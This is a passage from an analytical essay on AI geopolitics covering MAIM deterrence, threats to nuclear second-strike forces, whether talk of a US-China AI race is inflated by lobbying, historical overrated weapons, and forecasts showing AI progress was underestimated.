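The threat may also not be credible. A state that reveals how it could sabotage a data centre gives the owner a chance to fix the weakness, but if it keeps the method secret, the owner may not be deterred. Bombing a data centre that belongs to a nuclear power could provoke devastating retaliation. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states can start with quiet sabotage, as in the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, and can threaten other things the rival values. Limited attacks on a nuclear power can also happen without nuclear retaliation, as when Ukrainian drones damaged Russian strategic bombers in June 2025. But Stuxnet only delayed Iran, and a laboratory that loses a training run can start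 another.

The most serious objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks, and the event that triggers retaliation is unmistakable. Under MAIM, a government might have to attack in peacetime because its analysts think a training run has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that clear warnings, cyberattacks in place of missiles and remote data centres would keep any conflict small. These measures would reduce deaths, but they don't settle how much progress should trigger an attack. Their best reply is that the alternatives are worse, because a race for monopoly would provoke sabotage with no agreed limits, and a voluntary pause without verification would collapse.

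MAIM also depends on what governments expect from AI, so IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* starts its analysis of the theory with China's expectations. A government confident that its nuclear-armed submarines would survive an attack would have less reason to risk a war over a rival's data centre.

### Signs that retaliation is becoming less certain

A few findings would be strong evidence that AI was making second-strike forces vulnerable. At sea, one would be a trial in which sonar reliably detected slow, modern submarines from hundreds of kilometres away, or in which one navy followed all of another's missile submarines for weeks. On land, the equivalent would be satellites that tracked every missile truck despite cloud and decoys, and helped steer missiles in flight towards them. Missile defence would become a serious threat if interceptors cost less than the missiles they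 destroyed and stopped a large salvo that included realistic decoys. For command systems, the worst sign would be an intrusion into a network that its owners had isolated.

A country that achieved any of these would probably keep it secret, so its rivals' behaviour may be the best public evidence. They might send missile submarines to large lakes, which Andrew Lim, who has written with Fearon on deterrence, suggests as a refuge if submarines become easy to find at sea. The United States might put missiles on trucks, although Americans have never wanted them on their roads. Countries could also make such changes out of mistaken fear, so the changes would be stronger evidence if several countries with good intelligence made them at once. The United States, Russia and China are all still investing in new missile submarines.

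## Whether the expectations are inflated

American politicians describe AI as a race with a permanent winner, yet their navy is ordering missile submarines meant to last 40 years. One explanation for this mismatch is that the expectation of lasting dominance comes from hype, and that people repeat it mainly because it is useful to them.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) raised this problem in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, dated November 2017, two months after Putin's remark to Russian schoolchildren. They accepted that talk of a race had some basis, since research groups were competing for a small pool of talent and China had just announced its goal of leading the world in AI. But they thought such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

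Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge has since gone further, concluding in his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use China as a justification.

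The evidence from China mostly supports him. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which one of his co-authors wrote, adds that Beijing has made no concerted attempt to centralise the country's compute, which it would have to do to build AGI on the American model because its chips are scarce. "Fiction" fits the narrow claim that Beijing wants AGI in order to dominate everyone else, but it is too strong for the whole contest, since several Chinese founders want to build AGI and Beijing has taken more interest in it during 2026.

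An AI race that starts as a fiction can also become real. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when Trump published his AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### How the idea reached Washington

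Paul Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on China, traces the idea's history in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He starts with AI safety researchers, including Nick Bostrom's circle at Oxford, who noticed that advanced AI needs a great deal of compute and that governments could restrict it. At first they worried that anyone might misuse AI. In 2021 and 2022 the concern became that China, an authoritarian state, might get to AGI first. Jake Sullivan and other officials were meanwhile looking for "choke points", technologies that China could not easily replace. The chip controls of October 2022 drew on both ideas.

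Some policymakers had come from the research organisations that developed these ideas. Former CSET staff worked on the controls in the White House and the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, three beliefs became popular among American policymakers after OpenAI released ChatGPT: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good.

Triolo explains where the belief came from, not whether it is true. His history is also evidence against the idea that salesmen invented it, since most of the early advocates feared AI and wanted limits on it. Biden's officials seem to have been sincere, too. In public they justified the chip controls by citing China's military and its human rights abuses, but in private they told Axios that the aim behind all their decisions was to stay ahead of China in AI. People who inflate a threat for effect usually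 sound more alarmed in public than in private. But these officials were about to leave office and may have wanted their record to look far-sighted.

In 2017 Dario Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", but he now wants the democracies to win that race.

The critics have their own interests. Triolo's clients may want to keep trading with China. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funded much of the CSET work that the article criticises.

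### Who gains

Companies have cited the race when asking for public money since at least 2017. The *New Yorker* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

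Alexandr Wang, then running Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The claim could only have been true of government spending, because private investment in America was several times China's. Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. After Trump's second inauguration, Wang bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Jacob Helberg, who defended the proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project when he sat on the US-China commission, has advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces.

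The armed forces gain as well. Mark Esper, then defence secretary, cited China's ambitions in 2019 when he asked technology companies to work with the military. Two years later the National Security Commission on AI recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That was still about 0.2 per cent of the department's total, so if the generals were inflating the threat, they gained little AI funding from it at the time.

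The best-documented use of the AI race with China is as an argument against regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their minds when he brings up China, and start saying "we need to beat the Chinese", according to Responsible Statecraft. His firm paid for a website that told Californians a 2024 bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill but gave other reasons, so nobody knows how much the campaign mattered.

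The same argument has appeared in many other disputes:

- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.
- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and used it to support every request, including looser copyright rules.
- Lobbyists for a ban on state AI laws said that a "state-by-state system will only slow us down", according to Lawfare.
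- The AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology companies, has found the argument in disputes over antitrust and data privacy.
- A group with backing from technology figures paid influencers to present China as a technological threat, according to a WIRED report that Capelouto (2026) cites in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*.

These people mostly claim that China will "take the lead" or "get the upper hand", and few say the loser will be at the winner's mercy. A lobbyist who wants to stop a bill doesn't need to predict a decisive strategic advantage, because mentioning China is enough. So the lobbying explains why Washington talks so much about a race better than it explains why some people expect lasting dominance.

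Anthropic also cites the race as a reason to withhold chips from China, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell them. Nvidia earns more if officials think AI is ordinary enough to export, so companies can profit from scepticism as well as alarm. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former partner at Andreessen's firm, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Such interests are a good reason to check people's claims, but they don't show that the claims are wrong.

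Rendall and colleagues compare the technology lobby to earlier groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. One example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s the US Air Force gave the highest estimates of how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have, while the army and navy, which would have lost money to a missile programme, gave lower ones. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of these missiles and that America was ahead. The evidence had been ambiguous enough for each service to believe what suited its budget, without needing to lie.

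### Weapons that were supposed to be decisive

Governments have also overrated weapons without pressure from lobbyists. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops released more than 150 tonnes of chlorine gas. Fritz Haber, the chemist who organised the attack, hoped gas would break the deadlock of the trenches. The French line gave way along about four miles, but the German commanders had too few reserves nearby to exploit the gap. Allied soldiers had improvised masks within days, and the British used gas themselves that September. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the war, roughly 1 per cent of the military dead. It fell short of its inventors' hopes because the enemy could copy it and protect against it, and the wind could blow it back.

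Expectations of the bomber were higher still. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in 1921 that bombing cities would end a war before armies could affect the outcome, and Stanley Baldwin told the British parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". In 1937 British planners expected a 60-day German attack to kill 600,000 people, but German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. Radar and fast fighters had made bombers much easier to stop, crews often missed their targets by miles, and civilians did not force their governments to surrender. Bombing did enormous damage to Germany and Japan later in the war, but only after years of fighting and heavy aircraft losses.

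The American nuclear monopoly is the closest precedent for a decisive strategic advantage. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make Stalin easier to deal with. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build its own. It took four, with help from spies. In the meantime, Stalin tightened his control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first, and Stalin correctly judged that it would not use them over disputes like the one about Polish elections.

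The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 attempts by one state to coerce another between 1918 and 2001. Threats by nuclear powers succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for threats by other states. They concluded that nuclear weapons are useful for deterring attacks but poor at forcing concessions. The comparison may understate the value of nuclear weapons, because nuclear powers might make more ambitious demands and because the data leave out countries that gave way before being threatened. Matthew Kroenig, who looked only at crises between nuclear powers, found that the side with the larger arsenal usually did better. Neither result suggests that nuclear weapons allowed any state to dictate to all the others.

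In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which he hoped would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The United States spent roughly $30 billion on it over ten years and never deployed a missile shield. Lasers and interceptors in space were much harder to build than Reagan had expected, and the Soviet Union could have responded with more missiles and decoys for less than the shield would have cost.

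Two of these weapons affected diplomacy before anybody knew how well they would work. Fear of the bomber helped persuade Britain and France to give way to Hitler at Munich in 1938. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to enormous cuts in nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev wanted the shield confined to the laboratory and Reagan refused. The next year Gorbachev dropped this demand, and the two signed a treaty on shorter-range missiles. A mistaken expectation about AI could do similar damage. For example, Triolo suggests that Beijing might attack Taiwan if it thought American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made there.

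### When the doubters were wrong

People have also underestimated new technology, sometimes disastrously. In 1945, Admiral William Leahy told Truman, speaking "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off.

China's rulers made a more damaging mistake by doing little to match British weapons in the 40 years after 1793. That year the Qianlong emperor told George III that China had no need of British manufactures, though some historians think this was a diplomatic pose. In the war of 1839 to 1842, British steamships towed warships up Chinese rivers, and the British outgunned the forts. Britain took Hong Kong and made China open five ports. China did not regain full control of its tariffs until about 1930.

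The Opium War is a much better precedent for a decisive strategic advantage than the bomber. Britain imposed its terms, and China could not undo them for almost 90 years. But Britain's lead came from decades of industrial growth, not one invention, and it didn't stop others from catching up. American steamships frightened Japan into opening its ports in 1854, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia.

Such a list is weak evidence, because anyone choosing the cases already knows how they turned out. Gas, the bomber and Reagan's shield are famous partly because they disappointed people, and a writer who wanted the opposite conclusion could choose the cannon that broke medieval castles or the machine guns of colonial armies. Even a random sample of four disappointments would prove little. If 30 per cent of supposedly decisive weapons really were decisive, four chosen at random would all fail to be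 decisive about a quarter of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24).

The failures happened because rivals copied the weapon, found a defence, or correctly guessed that its owner would not use it. These rivals were only a few years apart in technology, whereas Britain was decades ahead of China. Aschenbrenner claims that AI could turn a lead of a few years into one equivalent to decades, and the history of gas and bombers can't refute that.

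Horowitz pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that military AI might spread quickly if it came from private companies, which would leave first movers with little advantage. If commercial AI proved hard to adapt for war, the leading powers would gain more. So far the first case looks closer, since the Pentagon's targeting system has used a commercial model and both sides in Ukraine put the same Nvidia processors in their drones.

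### Forecasts of AI have mostly been too low

The strongest reply to the charge of hype is that AI has progressed faster than most people predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Mostly only company leaders were too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

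| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd's own forecast, higher than most) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (also his, well above average) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
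| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row is the most striking. In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Their estimates were almost 28 years too late. Todd had given it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

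Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he also graded himself harshly. His forecast of AI revenue may turn out too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a less dramatic picture. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasters were also fairly close on most other tests. On one programming test, they expected 88 per cent and AI reached 81.

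The boldest well-known forecast was also too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, has AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's writers (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to 75 per cent. That is still a much smaller error than being decades too slow.

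Criticism that relies on doubts about the technology has therefore become weaker. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, stresses doubts about whether and when AGI will be feasible. It also treats the geopolitical story as a way to justify huge projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, and its point about who benefits from that story still holds.

### Two kinds of hype

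The forecasting record is mainly evidence about what AI can do, rather than what it will do for a state's power. A writer for the Lowy Institute notes that Dan Wang, who wrote a book on China's engineers, doubts that AI will give any country a decisive strategic advantage, though he is not a sceptic of AI itself. Wang points out that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the bomb. Someone with his view could have predicted every result in Todd's table and still expect no country to dominate.

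Forecasts of AI's wider effects have not been similarly overcautious so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $100 billion a year, and that figure is growing very quickly, but it equals only about 0.3 per cent of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. The people who were least wrong about AI's abilities also expected the economy to change little for a while.

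*AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic had about $65 billion. One of the scenario's two endings extends to conquest of the galaxy. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses the scenario as speculative science fiction. That is a fair description of the ending, which nobody can check yet, but the revenue forecast was too low.

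The two claims are related, because a large enough surprise in what AI can do would make a surprise in national power more likely. Among the tests that Epoch AI describes, forecasters were furthest off in 2025 on Cybench, which measures hacking. They expected AI to score 62 per cent, and it reached 82. Hacking is the ability that a government could use against a rival soonest.
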